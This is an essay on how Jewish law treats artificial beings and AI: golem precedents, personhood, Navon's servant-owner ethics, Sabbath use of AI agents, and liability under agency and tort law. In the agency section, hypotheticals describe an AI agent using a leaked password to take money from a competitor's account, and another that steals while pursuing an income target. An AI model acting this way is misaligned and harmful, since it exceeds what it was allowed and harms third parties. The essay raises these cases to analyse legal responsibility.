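Rashi, commenting on the creation of Adam, says that animals have a living soul too, but that humans also received intelligence and speech. Maharsha calls speech the power of the soul. Bleich infers from Maharsha that if Rava's man had possessed a soul and been able to speak, Zeira would not have destroyed him.

Zeira's method resembles the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine shows intelligence by conversing so well that people cannot tell it from a human. Any current chatbot would have answered Zeira, so chatbots have speech if speech simply means producing sensible replies.

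The commentators seem to have meant more than that. Killing a person who cannot speak is murder, so the ability to talk cannot be what makes someone a person. Leiner said that a mute human has the capacity for speech but a physical defect blocks it, whereas Rava's man lacked the capacity itself. Emden also used silence as evidence about understanding. In the Talmud, failing to answer counted against Rava's man, but nobody said that a good answer would have proved him human.

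Navon accepts that conversation cannot establish consciousness and offers two explanations of why Zeira spoke to the artificial man. Zeira may have had a supernatural ability to detect the potential for speech, a potential that even a mute person has. Or, as Leiner held, he already knew that his colleagues had made the man and spoke to him only as a final check. The second explanation fits the story better, since Zeira at once names the man's makers. Bleich also argues that Zeira must have known beforehand, because silence alone would not have distinguished an artificial man from a mute human.

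In a thirteenth-century version of the Jeremiah story that Bleich quotes, a golem who speaks well tells his makers to reverse the letters, and he turns to ashes. Nobody in the story asks whether destroying him is murder. The story is weak legal evidence, since it is a warning against idolatry and the golem himself requests the act. But it counts against the idea that every Jewish source would protect a golem that could talk.

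Mitch Marcus, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in Reconstructing Judaism's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem* that ChatGPT speaks without thinking, whereas the golem could think but not speak. He explains language models through a programming exercise in which a program counts which words follow each pair of words in a text, then writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Trained on Shakespeare, it produces lines such as "Indeed the duke; and had a very good friend." ChatGPT uses far more powerful mathematics and bases its predictions on thousands of preceding words, but Marcus thinks it is still predicting text, regardless of whether it is true. When he asked it for his own biography, it described his field correctly but invented a doctorate from Stanford.

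Marcus's evidence comes from a May 2023 version, and his claim that such a program would struggle with a simple word problem about apples is out of date. Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next word also doesn't settle what it learned in order to predict well. His contrast depends on using the golem of the Prague legend, since Emden's golem could neither speak nor think. His argument is most useful as a warning that fluent speech is poor evidence of a mind, because people tend to assume that whatever produces language means what it says.

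### Nevins and Navon

Nevins denies machines personhood because they cannot feel responsible, fear failure or love. He had already allowed in 2019 that machines might generate speech, so chatbots do not undermine his conclusion. He also considers the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that consciousness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention, and that engineers could give a machine something similar. Such a machine would describe its awareness much as people do. Nevins would still not count it as a person, because he holds that the essence of ethics is that people feel responsible for one another's well-being.

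He calls it reductive to define a person as someone born to a person, and prefers to define a person as an actor who relates to others with responsibility and reciprocity. Infants and people in comas cannot do this. He answers that they belong to a class whose members generally can, whereas machines do not. But human beings belong to that class by birth, so he still relies on descent, the criterion he called reductive, to include people who fail his test. He also wavers on whether machines could ever be persons. He writes that they "currently" have no sense of self, which could change as the technology does. Yet he also says that people can manufacture intelligence but never a soul.

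Navon is more open to the idea that a machine could be a person. He argues that Jewish thought defines a person as a being with a human soul, which he equates with what philosophers call human-level consciousness. In his view, today's systems have no minds and are not persons, but a conscious machine would be a person. It would belong to another species, because being human also requires a human body. It would have the same moral accountability as humans and the same claim to moral consideration, but it could not marry a human.

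This argument depends mainly on the step from soul to consciousness, which not all of Navon's sources support. Cordovero thought it preposterous that a person could bring a soul down into a created body. Navon responds by citing Meir Abulafia, a medieval Spanish rabbi who believed that God would supply the soul if the maker were perfectly righteous. Turing similarly suggested to his religious critics that people who built thinking machines would only be providing homes for souls that God creates. Navon also concedes that a human can have a soul without consciousness, since Jewish law holds that a person in an irreversible coma still has a soul. He doesn't know of a reliable test for consciousness either, so for a machine that might be conscious he applies the rule that doubts about biblical law call for strictness.

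## Owning artificial servants and treating them under doubt

An owner can behave badly toward a machine even if the machine is not a person. Halakhah has no rules written for this situation, so Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, used the laws of slavery in Maimonides's code as a model.

### Maimonides's last law on slaves

Leviticus 25 bars Israelites from working one another harshly, but this protection does not extend to slaves from other nations. A master could work them "with rigor" and for life, as JTA notes. *The Treatment of Non-Israelite Slaves from Moses to Moses* quotes two Talmudic rabbis on the verse "You shall work them forever". Rav Yehudah taught that, because of this verse, anyone who frees such a slave violates a commandment. Samuel took it to mean that God gave slaves for work but not for humiliation. According to the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals, killing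 such a slave was a capital crime, and a slave went free if his master severely and permanently injured him.

Maimonides begins the last of his laws on slaves by conceding that a master may work a gentile slave relentlessly. But he says piety and wisdom require the master to be merciful and just. The master should give the slave some of every dish he eats, as the early sages did. They also fed their animals and slaves before they ate. The master should not disgrace the slave by hand or by word. He should not shout at him, but should speak calmly and listen to his complaints.

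Maimonides then gives several reasons. Job pointed out that the God who made him in the womb also made his servant. The descendants of Abraham, to whom God gave just laws, are merciful to everyone. People must imitate God, whose mercies, according to a psalm, "are over all His works". Finally, whoever shows mercy will receive it.

Navon (2025), summarizing his research on this passage in *Finding Virtue in the Laws of Slaves*, reads it as a demand for compassion toward every person. In a separate lesson, he explains that slaves had the lowest standing in society, so if a master must treat even a slave with compassion, he must certainly treat everyone else that way.

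### The virtuous servant owner

The robots in Navon's argument are "mindless humanoids", which look and act like people but experience nothing. He developed the idea before ChatGPT appeared, but said in Jewish Life's *Souls, Silicon and Sanity* that all of it applies to today's chatbots.

Navon argues that people attribute beliefs and feelings to a machine that makes eye contact, follows their movements and makes friendly gestures, even when they know better. Someone who gets used to bullying such a machine may then become harder toward people. Navon takes this argument from Kant, who wrote that a man who has his dog shot once it can no longer work for him breaks no duty to the dog, but damages the kindness he owes to other people.

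Kindness to machines may lead their owners to prefer them to other people, who are more difficult company, and to spend on them the time and money that people need. An owner therefore has to treat the machine decently without mistaking the relationship for a real one.

Navon thinks Maimonides's law can lead owners to treat robots decently and still keep them at a distance. Its rules about food do not apply to a robot, but an owner can say "please" and "thank you", keep his temper and refrain from hitting it. Navon also adapts the duty to listen to complaints, proposing that designers program the robot to object when its owner abuses it. The distance comes from the robot's status as a servant. An owner who came to believe that the relationship was genuine would have to see himself as a slaveholder. Since he finds slavery abhorrent, he will remember that he is dealing with a machine.

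In his doctoral thesis, *The Moral Status of Artificial Intelligence*, Navon (2023) sorts Maimonides's reasons by whether they apply to a robot. Job's point about the womb does not apply, because it depends on the slave being human. The duty to imitate God does apply, because it concerns the master's character. The promise of mercy also applies. The Talmud makes this promise to anyone who is merciful "to the creatures", but Maimonides omitted those words, and Navon infers that it does not matter who or what is shown mercy. This is a lot to infer from a short omission in a law about human slaves. Navon also cites Rabbi Yosef Engel (1859–1919) of Kraków, who thought that people should treat a being made through the mystical *Sefer Yetzirah* as a "Canaanite slave", the rabbinic term for a gentile one. Navon admits that the golem is an imperfect match for a modern machine.

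Navon contrasts his position with two others. One is that robots are tools and their users owe them nothing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended this view in a 2010 essay, "Robots Should Be Slaves", after finding that people were repelled by the idea of turning off a humanoid robot. Navon agrees that robots are tools, but thinks their treatment still matters because it affects the owner. The other position is that robots deserve some of the moral consideration that people receive. Philosophers such as Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher argue that nobody can look inside another mind, so people have to go by behavior and relationships. Navon answers that consciousness is what counts, however hard it is to detect.

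Navon also rejects two compromises. Jordan Wales proposes that users redirect their empathy to the unknown people whose interactions shaped the machine's personality. Navon finds this impractical, like trying to think of a child's parents while talking to the child. Raffaele Rodogno compares affection for a robot to sadness over Anna Karenina, which readers feel without believing she existed. Navon objects that a reader's relationship with Anna Karenina is passive and ends with the book, whereas a robot moves around the house and responds.

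Navon's solution relies on the owner's disgust at being a slaveholder, yet he recommends "servant" as a less polarizing term than "slave". Many people have worked as servants without anyone thinking their employers monstrous, so the milder word may not produce the distance he wants. His claim that cruelty to robots spreads to people is empirical, but he supports it mainly with the arguments of other philosophers, and he acknowledges that some of them disagree.

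### The slavery objection

Many readers will think a law of slavery is a poor source of ethics. The same law let masters own human beings, and Maimonides's appeal to mercy left that power intact. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who oppose robot rights, also argue that calling a robot a slave makes it seem human and puts its user in the position of a slave owner. Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery in Maryland, gave firsthand testimony that owning people corrupts the owner. He described a kind and pious mistress whom slaveholding made fierce.

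Navon replies that no form of human slavery can be justified today. In his view, biblical law accommodated an ancient institution that later Jewish thought worked to soften. He uses the comparison only for the owner's conduct, not for other questions such as who pays when a slave does damage, and a machine has no will for its owner to override. He blames the conduct of Douglass's mistress on the belief of her time that one must not treat a slave as a human being, the opposite of what Maimonides taught. This reading is generous, since Douglass blamed slavery itself.

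The reply shows that Navon does not defend slavery, but not that he needs a law about it. His later chapter on personhood cites a law that does not involve owning anyone. Exodus bans steps up to the altar so that no one climbing them exposes himself to the stones. According to an early rabbinic commentary, the stones feel nothing, but people who respect them will learn to respect one another. This supports courtesy toward machines for the same reason as Maimonides's law. The altar law does not keep the owner at a distance, but a law of "servants" may not do much better.

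### Making conscious machines

Navon does not extend the servant model to a machine that has experiences. *Artificially intelligent sex bots and female slavery* (2022) also examines whether people may enslave artificial beings, and draws on Jewish sources for a duty to protect them.

The difficult case is a conscious robot designed to enjoy its work. Some philosophers think making one would be acceptable if it had a good life. Navon denies that contentment is enough for a good life. He follows Maimonides, who reads a verse in Jeremiah as saying that the highest human goal is to know God and to practice mercy, justice and righteousness. Navon argues that a conscious being needs the freedom to work toward that goal. If its makers program it to relieve them of their burdens, they take away this freedom and wrong it, however happy it is.

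Anyone who thinks that a good life consists of satisfied desires will reject the premise. Someone who accepts it might still allow a milder design, such as a robot that likes being helpful but can stop working and study. That robot would still be free to develop, and human children also inherit temperaments they did not choose.

Navon also opposes making conscious robots as children, friends or partners. He bases this on the Talmud's account of Rava's artificial man, whom Rabbi Zeira returned to dust. In rabbinic law a great sage's conduct can serve as a precedent, and Navon thinks this applies here whether or not the event happened. He concludes that halakhah forbids making any conscious being in human form.

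The ban is Navon's own interpretation of a non-legal story, and the story gives it little support. Zeira's act is most relevant to what someone may do with such a being once it exists. The same Talmudic passage also permits making the calf. Permission to make an animal does not necessarily extend to making a human being, but it does rule out a general objection to artificial life.

### The rule of doubt

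People may one day own a machine without knowing whether it is a person. For this case, Navon relies on the rule that doubts about biblical law call for strictness, while doubts about rabbinic law allow leniency.

He cites two Talmudic passages that show the rule covers both uncertain facts and unsettled law. The first concerns an egg that may have been laid on a festival, which would make it forbidden that day. The passage discusses why the rabbis were strict about the doubtful egg if the ban itself is only rabbinic. Under the second, when two sages disagree, a person should follow the stricter one on a biblical law and the more lenient one on a rabbinic law.

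Navon argues that people must treat a machine as a full person once there is a reasonable doubt about whether it has human-level consciousness. Murder violates a biblical prohibition, and so, according to the authorities he cites, does inflicting pain. If a machine might have human-level consciousness, destroying it might be murder and mistreating it might be cruelty. He does not think today's systems raise such a doubt.

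He does not define "reasonable", and halakhah has ways of dismissing a doubt. One is to follow the majority. If someone finds meat in the street of a town with nine kosher butchers and one non-kosher butcher, the Talmud lets him assume it is kosher. Another is presumption, by which a thing keeps its last known status until there is evidence of a change. A decisor could argue that machines have always been mindless and that the parts of a new one certainly began that way. But older machines are a poor guide to one that engineers have built to be different. The Talmud also makes an exception to the majority rule when a life is at stake. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, people must dig even when they do not know whether anyone is under the rubble or still alive. But that exception exists to save human beings, and it is disputed whether a machine should count as one.

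A decisor might also find two doubts instead of one. The machine may not be conscious, and Hakham Tzvi may have been right that the ban on murder does not protect a being that no woman bore. Halakhah is generally lenient when two independent doubts combine, even about a biblical law. Navon rejects Hakham Tzvi's limit, so for him only the doubt about consciousness remains.

Even if the doubt stands, it justifies only some of the treatment owed to a person, because the rule applies to one prohibition at a time. The Mishnah discusses the *koy*, an animal the rabbis could not classify as wild or domestic. They forbade its fat, as if it were domestic, and required people to cover its blood after slaughter, as if it were wild. By the same reasoning, people should avoid destroying or hurting a machine that might be conscious, but should not count it toward a prayer quorum, because leaving it out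 is the strict course there. The rule does not obviously ban enslaving it either. Navon concedes that the Bible allowed slavery and bases his objection on its later rejection.

Strictness can harm people when a machine's possible interests conflict with theirs. Navon himself warns that people who wrongly attribute personhood to machines may divert resources to them or even sacrifice human lives for them. Suppose a rescuer can save either a person or a computer that might be conscious. If the computer has the full status of a person, the rescuer has no reason to choose the human. It is more plausible that the definite duty to save a human life outweighs a doubtful duty to a machine, but Navon does not say how to rank them. In disputes over money, Jewish law generally leaves property with its holder until the claimant proves his case, so doubt alone would not entitle a machine to wages.

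### The risk of idolatry

Some rabbis worry more about giving machines too much status than too little. Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone directs Tech Tribe, a Chabad-affiliated group for Jews in the technology industry. He warned in Jewish Insider in 2026 that by ascribing emotions, consciousness and soul to AI, "we risk transforming a sophisticated instrument into an idol".

The biblical mockery of idols fits chatbots only partly. Israel365 News' *Hasidic rabbis rule* quotes Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, who applied Psalm 115 to technology. The idols in the psalm have mouths but cannot speak, which is no longer true of machines. But Sacks's main concern was that technology becomes idolatry when people value things, however intelligent, more than they value other people.

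Believing that something has a soul is not itself idolatry. According to a Lehrhaus discussion of extraterrestrial life, Maimonides wrote that the stars and heavenly spheres have "a soul, knowledge, and intellect", yet he codified the ban on worshipping them. Lightstone's warning is therefore more convincing as a prediction that people who credit a machine with a soul will start to revere it or defer to it. The rule of doubt requires neither reverence nor deference. People digging through rubble on the Sabbath do not have to believe that anyone is alive underneath, and an owner can likewise refrain from hurting a machine without believing that it has a soul.

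## Agency, Sabbath work and ritual acts done through machines

When an owner gives a machine work to do, the question in Jewish law is whose act that work is. The rules come from the law of agency, which the rabbis developed for human messengers.

### When another person's act counts as one's own

The Mishnah lets a man betroth a woman, and lets her accept, either in person or through an agent. In the Talmud's discussion (Kiddushin 41b), quoted in English in Sefaria's *The Algorithm Ate My Homework*, Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korḥah derives the general rule that a person's agent is like the person himself. He bases it on the Passover sacrifice, since Exodus commands the whole assembly of Israel to slaughter the lamb but only one person in each group does it.

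An agent's act counts as the sender's. When an agent betroths a woman, the man who sent him is betrothed to her. The rule also covers divorce, tithing, buying and selling, but not acts that a biblical verse requires a particular person to do himself. Exodus says that a master pierces the ear of a slave who declines to go free, and an early rabbinic commentary infers that the master cannot send an agent to do it.

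An agent must also share the sender's obligation, so a gentile could not separate a Jewish farmer's tithes. Rabbis are more flexible about business. Rabbi Shneur Zalman Fradkin of Lublin (1830–1902), whom Nevins cites, explained that a gentile may conduct business for a Jew but may not complete a commandment for him.

### The elephant and the monkey

On the Sabbath, a Jew may walk only a set distance from the place where he is staying. If he leaves food at a spot within that distance before the Sabbath begins, the spot becomes his legal base for the day, and he can walk the full distance from there. According to the Talmud (Eruvin 31b), if he sends the food with an elephant or a monkey, the arrangement is valid only if he has asked another person to receive the food from the animal.

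Rav Ḥisda adds that the sender must stand and watch the animal deliver it. He need not watch the human recipient, because, as Rav Yeḥiel says, an agent presumably carries out his task.

Later rabbis called the animal's part "a monkey's act", meaning a mechanical step with no legal effect of its own, and applied the idea to bills of divorce. Jews in medieval Germany and France followed Rashi's grandson Rabbenu Tam in allowing a husband to send the document with a gentile courier and appoint in writing a Jew at the destination to deliver it to his wife. Nevins infers that if an obligated person begins and completes an act, someone or something without the obligation may carry out a step in between.

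An AI agent that only forwards a signed document fits this precedent well. The user should still check that the document arrived, since the presumption of reliability covers the human recipient but not the monkey. The precedent gives less support to an AI agent that chooses the recipient or drafts the terms, because the monkey only carries things.

### No agency for wrongdoing

Agency normally fails when the task is a sin. If a man sends a competent adult to start a fire that damages someone's property, only the person sent is liable. The Talmud (Kiddushin 42b, in the translation on Sefaria) explains this by asking whose words one should obey when those of the Master, God, conflict with those of the student, a human being. The agent should have obeyed God, who had already forbidden the act.

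Shammai the Elder did not accept the rule for murder. In a passage on Sefaria, he holds that a man who sends an agent to kill is liable. His proof is the rebuke to King David, who had arranged for a soldier to die in battle: "You have slain him with the sword of the children of Ammon."

The Talmud limits the rule in a discussion of courtyards (Bava Metzia 10b). A person's enclosed yard can acquire ownerless property for him when it lands there. But suppose that a neighbor's goat wanders in and the owner of the yard shuts the gate to steal it. If the yard is his agent, and there is no agency for wrongdoing, he might escape liability for the theft. Two sages explain why he does not:

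- Ravina says that the sender is exempt only when the agent is himself obligated to avoid the wrong. A courtyard has no obligations, so its owner is liable.
- Rav Sama says that the sender is exempt only when the agent could choose whether to act. Things enter a courtyard whether it "wants" them or not, so again its owner is liable.

In Talmudic law, wives and slaves could not pay the fine for theft because they did not control their own property. This could be raised as an objection to Ravina's test, since it seems to make a man who sent them to steal liable in their place. The Talmud answers that they do have a duty not to steal and only lack the money. A wife must pay if she is later divorced, and a slave if he is freed. Nevins counts a machine's inability to pay fines among the reasons for holding its user responsible. But by the Talmud's reasoning, giving the machine a bank account or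 an insurance policy would not make it obligated.

### Whether the two tests differ

Nevins writes that the Talmud proposes some cases on which Ravina and Rav Sama might disagree but ultimately finds their positions compatible. He combines the two positions into one rule, under which a sender escapes liability only if the agent could both resist the order and be held liable for the wrong.

Two cases suggest that Ravina and Rav Sama really disagree. In one, a priest, who may not marry a divorced woman, sends an ordinary Jew to betroth one for him. In the other, a man asks a woman to shave the corners of the head, which Leviticus forbids to men but not to women. Both agents are free to refuse, and neither is bound by the prohibition, so the sender is liable according to Ravina and exempt according to Rav Sama. The Talmud then returns to courtyards without retracting this difference. The Israeli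 rabbi and physicist Michael Abraham, in *Kiddushin, Chapter 2, 5783, Lecture 24*, also treats the priest's case as a practical difference between the two views.

In another lecture, Abraham explains why such cases are difficult. The argument about the Master and the student is weaker here, because God never forbade the agent to do this act. One can still argue that the agent should have refused to bring about the sender's sin.

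Nevins's reading is harmless for a courtyard, which fails both tests. It matters for anything that can refuse but has no obligations.

### AI agents that can refuse

In 2019, Nevins held the human liable because a machine has no obligations and cannot refuse an order. When Scribe Quarterly reprinted the passage six years later, it called that interval "several lifetimes for AI". Nevins did foresee a future assistant that might decline to drive an alcoholic to a liquor store. Companies now train their models to decline some requests, so his claim that a machine cannot refuse an order is out of date.

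Suppose a shopkeeper gives an AI agent a leaked password and tells it to pay his supplier with money from a competitor's account. The model behind the agent often refuses such requests, but this time the agent makes the payment.

For Ravina, the software's refusals make no difference, because the commandment against stealing does not bind software. The theft is therefore the shopkeeper's own act. For Rav Sama, the result depends on whether the software could really have chosen not to steal. If it could, the shopkeeper is not liable as the sender, although he is still guilty of encouraging a wrong. The software cannot be held liable either, so the competitor could not pursue anyone as the thief. In the priest's case, by contrast, the agent who could refuse is at least a person with duties of his own.

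There are good reasons to doubt that a model's refusal is what Rav Sama meant. He spoke of an agent who acts only if he wants to. A skeptic could say that a model trained by its developer to decline certain requests makes no more of a choice than a gate that stays locked to some visitors. The reason behind the rule fits poorly too. The human agent should have obeyed God instead of his sender, whereas a model that declines is following its developer's instructions instead of its user's, and both sets of instructions are "words of the student". Someone who thinks that models make real choices will find the comparison with a gate unfair, and the Talmud has no test to settle the argument.

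Universitas Scholarium's *The Long Hand* offers another reason for holding the user responsible. The essay concedes that models decline requests, but argues that courts cannot recognize a refusal as a moral judgment. It therefore treats an AI agent as the user's "long hand". The idea comes from the Talmud, where a courtyard may acquire things as an extension of its owner's hand rather than as his agent. On this view, neither Ravina's test nor Rav Sama's is needed, since no agent stands between the user and the act. The essay also proposes that systems record each refusal with the rule behind it and make users acknowledge any override, which would show who made the decision. The publisher has an interest in holding users responsible, because it runs an AI platform whose terms do so.

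The dispute matters less for practical law than it might seem, because Moses Isserles adopted Ravina's test in his additions to the Shulḥan Arukh. Under that test, agency applies even to a wrong if the agent is not obligated. Nevins quotes this ruling in a footnote. Part of his description of machines no longer holds, but his conclusion about human responsibility survives because it can rest on the machine's lack of obligation. Refusing more often does not bring a model any closer to being obligated.

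Jewish law might place some duties on machines if they became persons. Rabbi Aryeh Klapper's *Machine Will Do and Machine Will Learn* (2022) considers beings with consciousness, practical judgment and free will but no biological body. It compares them with publicly held corporations, which Rabbi Asher Weiss regards as bound by rational duties such as not stealing, but not by decrees such as the Sabbath or the ban on interest. If the comparison holds, Ravina's test would exempt a person who sent such a being to steal from liability as its sender, but not a person who sent it to break the Sabbath. Klapper presents these thoughts as preliminary, and no current system clearly meets his three conditions.

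A user's exact instructions also matter. In the Talmud, a man who sends fire with a child who then does damage is exempt in human courts but liable under the laws of Heaven. Ravina's test seems to make the man liable in human courts too, because a child is not obligated. A lesson from Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious academy, quotes the medieval commentator Ritva's explanation that the man handed over the fire but did not tell the child to do damage. By this reasoning, a shopkeeper who orders a theft is in a worse legal position than one who gives an AI agent his passwords, asks it to raise this month's income and later finds that it has stolen. In the second case, the laws of damages are more useful than the law of agency.

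### The plow and the donkey

The Torah forbids Jews to do certain kinds of labor on the Sabbath and tells them to let their animals rest. A man who plows with his animal is fully liable for the labor, but one who loads a donkey and drives it from one domain to another is not (Shabbat 153b). Both acts are forbidden, so the Talmud has to explain why only plowing carries full liability.

Part of the explanation is that a person is fully liable for carrying only if he lifts the object, moves it and sets it down himself. A man who puts a load on a donkey that is already walking, and removes it when the donkey stops, has not done the whole act.

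Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, also considers who is in control. The plowman yokes and controls his animal, so it is like a tool in a craftsman's hand. The donkey walks of its own accord, even if it pays some attention to the driver. The plowing is therefore the man's work in a way that the donkey's walking is not.

Rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka suggested in 2018 that a self-driving car resembles the donkey. The passenger names a destination, and the car decides when to turn, stop or take another route. An AI agent that receives a goal and plans its own steps is similar. Software that carries out one typed command at a time is closer to the yoked animal.

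Nahmanides was explaining a difference in liability, though, and did not permit anyone to drive a donkey on the Sabbath. Nevins also holds the user of an autonomous machine partly responsible, because the machine acts immediately after the command, which he thinks makes the act only partly indirect.

Nevins thus treats the same machine as a tool when assigning responsibility for a wrong, but as something more independent when deciding whether its work breaks the Sabbath. He justifies this apparent inconsistency with a suggestion by Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein (1933–2015) that Sabbath law concerns how a person acts, while the law of damages concerns the result. Nevins takes this as a reason to be more lenient about ritual and stricter about harm to other people. The policy is sensible, but it means that no single answer to whether a machine is "independent" can apply to every law.

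### Requests made during the Sabbath

Nevins holds that the way a person gives an instruction affects how serious the violation is. He counts typing as a form of writing, which is biblically forbidden labor. In his view, speaking to a machine that works out its own course of action breaks only a rabbinic rule, known as *shvut*, which protects the restfulness of the Sabbath. Letting a machine start forbidden work on one's behalf without any instruction breaks the same rule, as when a kitchen appliance recognizes someone and cooks their usual meal.

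Nevins compares a spoken request to a device with asking a gentile to do forbidden work, which the rabbis also banned. Many observant Jews accept hints, however, and see no violation if someone remarks that he is cold and a gentile friend turns up the heat. Nevins worries about extending this leniency freely to voice-controlled devices, because a person could then summon a car, order goods and have dinner cooked without "acting".

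He finds support in Nahmanides's commentary on Leviticus. Nahmanides pointed out that a person could avoid every forbidden labor and still spend the Sabbath measuring grain, weighing fruit and moving stones from house to house, while the shops stayed open and the market was full. The Torah therefore also requires actual rest.

Nevins rules that a Jew should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden labor on the Sabbath without a particular reason, such as illness or frailty, a threat to human dignity, or the needs of a commandment that day. A disabled person, for example, could take a self-driving car within the local Sabbath limits. Nobody may use the exception to order something for after the Sabbath, since preparing for the working week is also forbidden.

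### Leaving an AI agent running

Work arranged before the Sabbath is easier to permit. Jews must let their animals rest on the Sabbath but don't have to rest their tools, so a farmer may open an irrigation channel on Friday and let it water his field the next day. Nevins permits people to arrange a machine's work in advance, even without a special need, if it is clear that they did so beforehand and the work does not spoil the general experience of the day.

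Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* (2026) reported that in March 2026 someone asked on X whether a Jew could let an AI agent keep working if he had sent the last prompt on Friday afternoon. Dani Pattiz, a student at the Reform movement's seminary, thought this was allowed because religious Jews already set appliances in advance. Nevins mentioned the irrigation channels and acknowledged the argument that machines need no rest. The article added that an observant Jew might still avoid the practice because it could look like a violation.

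*Can I Let My AI Agent Run on Shabbat*, an answer on the website of the Hasidic movement Chabad, is more cautious and goes through three precedents:

- **The water mill.** Rava forbade people to load a mill with wheat on Friday and let it grind through the Sabbath, because the noise dishonors the day and others may think the owner is working it. Rav Yosef permitted it. Where there is no local custom, the article advises following Rava, except to avoid a financial loss.
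- **The vending machine.** Some authorities objected to sales taking effect on the Sabbath. The accepted custom permits them, since the owner does nothing and the customer starts the purchase. Many rabbis extend this to online shops, though some object that the seller stays involved until the goods ship.
- **The timer.** A timer starts new work on the Sabbath instead of continuing Friday's work, and some authorities opposed it for that reason. The practice became acceptable once timers were so common that nobody suspected their owners of breaking the Sabbath.

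The article concludes that an AI agent is difficult to permit while using one for the task is still unusual. Even if the practice becomes common, conducting one's affairs so visibly may detract from the holiness of the Sabbath.

The noise objection hardly applies to software on a distant server, and the objection about appearances should weaken as more people use AI agents, as it did with timers. The distinction some authorities draw between household and business use is harder to answer, because an AI agent that negotiates with customers all Saturday keeps its owner's business open rather than helping him rest, as a timer that switches off the bedroom light does.

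These permissions assume that nobody manages the process during the Sabbath, so an observant user cannot approve the AI agent's next step or correct an ordinary mistake until Saturday night. Yet if he told the agent to do something wrong, the act is still his under Ravina's test. A careful user would therefore give the agent narrower powers on Friday afternoon than on a weekday, when he can watch it.

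### Ritual acts

Nevins returns to the example of the monkey when he discusses ritual. A robot may bring a prayer book, a prayer shawl or tefillin (the small leather boxes worn during weekday morning prayer) to someone who cannot get up, but the person must then perform the commandment himself. Nevins applies the same rule to visiting the sick, comforting mourners and supporting the poor. A machine may assist, but a human must begin and complete the act.

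The rule is clear for tefillin, which nobody can wear on another person's behalf, but less clear for a letter of condolence. If a mourner's friend asks an AI system for a draft, revises it and sends it, he has begun and completed the act. If he sets up an AI agent to scan death notices and send letters in his name, he has started the software but may not know who has died, so it is hard to say that he comforted anyone.

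Nevins also argues that fulfilling a commandment requires human capacities such as compassion, gratitude, wonder and reverence. This goes further than the law of agency, which excluded the gentile from tithing only because he had no duty to tithe. The argument from obligation is stronger because it does not depend on what a machine can feel.

Even when Jewish law allows a person to act through an agent, the Talmud teaches that it is more of a commandment to act oneself. Klapper has used this principle to argue that citizens should not hand their political influence to corporations. He thinks a similar argument may apply to handing moral decisions to AI, even if the AI would decide better, because people who stop making such decisions may lose practice in moral reasoning.

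## Who pays when a machine causes harm

When an AI agent does damage that nobody ordered, rabbis turn from the law of agency to the law of damages in Bava Kamma, a tractate of the Mishnah and Talmud.

Jewish tort law is stricter about harm a person does himself than about harm his property does. *Contributory Negligence and Comparative Negligence in Jewish Tort Theory* (Rosensweig and Maged, 2023) explains that someone who directly causes harm generally has to pay even if he was not to blame, but for certain harms by property in his care, he pays only if he was negligent. To decide what he owes for damage by his property, a court has to establish what did the damage, whether that was its usual behavior, where it happened and how well he guarded it.

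### Ox, pit and fire

Exodus has separate laws for an ox that gores, an animal that grazes in someone else's field, an uncovered pit and a fire that spreads. The Mishnah groups them into four categories: ox, pit, fire and *maveh*, an obscure word that the Talmud takes to mean either an animal's tooth or a human being. In Sefaria's translation of *Seder Nezikin*, all four typically cause damage, and someone has a duty to guard them. The ox stands for every living creature a person owns. According to Maimonides's *Damages to Property*, Scripture mentions an ox only because it was the common case.

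Animals do damage in three ways, which the rabbis named horn, tooth and foot. "Horn" covers goring, pushing, biting, kicking and crouching on things to crush them. Farm animals do not normally do this, so the law treats an ox as innocent (*tam*) until it has gored three times and its owner has received a warning each time. After that it is forewarned (*mu'ad*). The owner of an innocent ox pays half the damage, and only out of the value of the ox, while the owner of a forewarned ox pays in full, from any of his property.

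Suppose an ox worth 60 gores a neighbor's animal and causes a loss of 200. If the ox is innocent, its owner owes half the loss, but only up to the value of the ox, so the neighbor can collect 60 rather than 100. If the ox is forewarned, its owner owes the full 200.

The Mishnah treats wild animals as forewarned from the start, including the wolf, lion, bear, leopard and snake. Rabbi Elazar exempts tame ones, except for snakes.

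"Tooth" means eating, and "foot" means breaking things by walking on or into them. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 4* notes that an animal that eats someone's crops is not trying to do damage, unlike one that gores. But animals eat and walk all the time, so their owners should expect such losses and must pay in full, even the first time. Since Exodus speaks of an animal in "another's field", owners pay only for damage on the victim's premises, and people have to look after their own goods in the street.

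A person who digs a pit in a public place pays for an ox or donkey that falls in, but not for equipment. A person who lights a fire pays for what it burns in the open, but not for things hidden from view. The table applies these rules to a loss of 200 when the person responsible has not taken proper care.

| Cause of the loss | Payment |
|---|---|
| An innocent ox worth 60 gores | 60 |
| An innocent ox worth 150 gores | 100 |
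| A forewarned ox worth 60 gores | 200 |
| An animal tramples goods on the victim's premises | 200 |
| An animal tramples goods in the street | 0 |
| A donkey falls into a pit | 200 |
| Tools fall into a pit | 0 |
| A fire burns standing grain | 200 |
| A fire burns tools hidden under the grain | 0 for the tools |

The Mishnah's first chapter also lists an ox that does damage on the victim's premises as forewarned, so the first two payments would be 200 if the goring happened there. A later chapter attributes that view to Rabbi Tarfon. His colleagues required the owner of an innocent ox to pay only half the damage wherever the ox gored, and the law follows them.

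### Which category fits AI

Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma* compares AI to a pit because it stays in one place as code on a computer, to a fire because it may be able to spread to other computers, and to an animal because it makes choices. The classification affects what the owner must pay for. If AI is a pit, its owner need not pay for a vehicle that it wrecks. If AI is a fire, he may not have to pay for falsified financial records, because they count as covered goods. The column also cites Rabbi Shaul Moshe Alter, who has written a book on software in halakhah and suggests that a computer virus could be a fire, since it does its harm somewhere else, or a movable pit.

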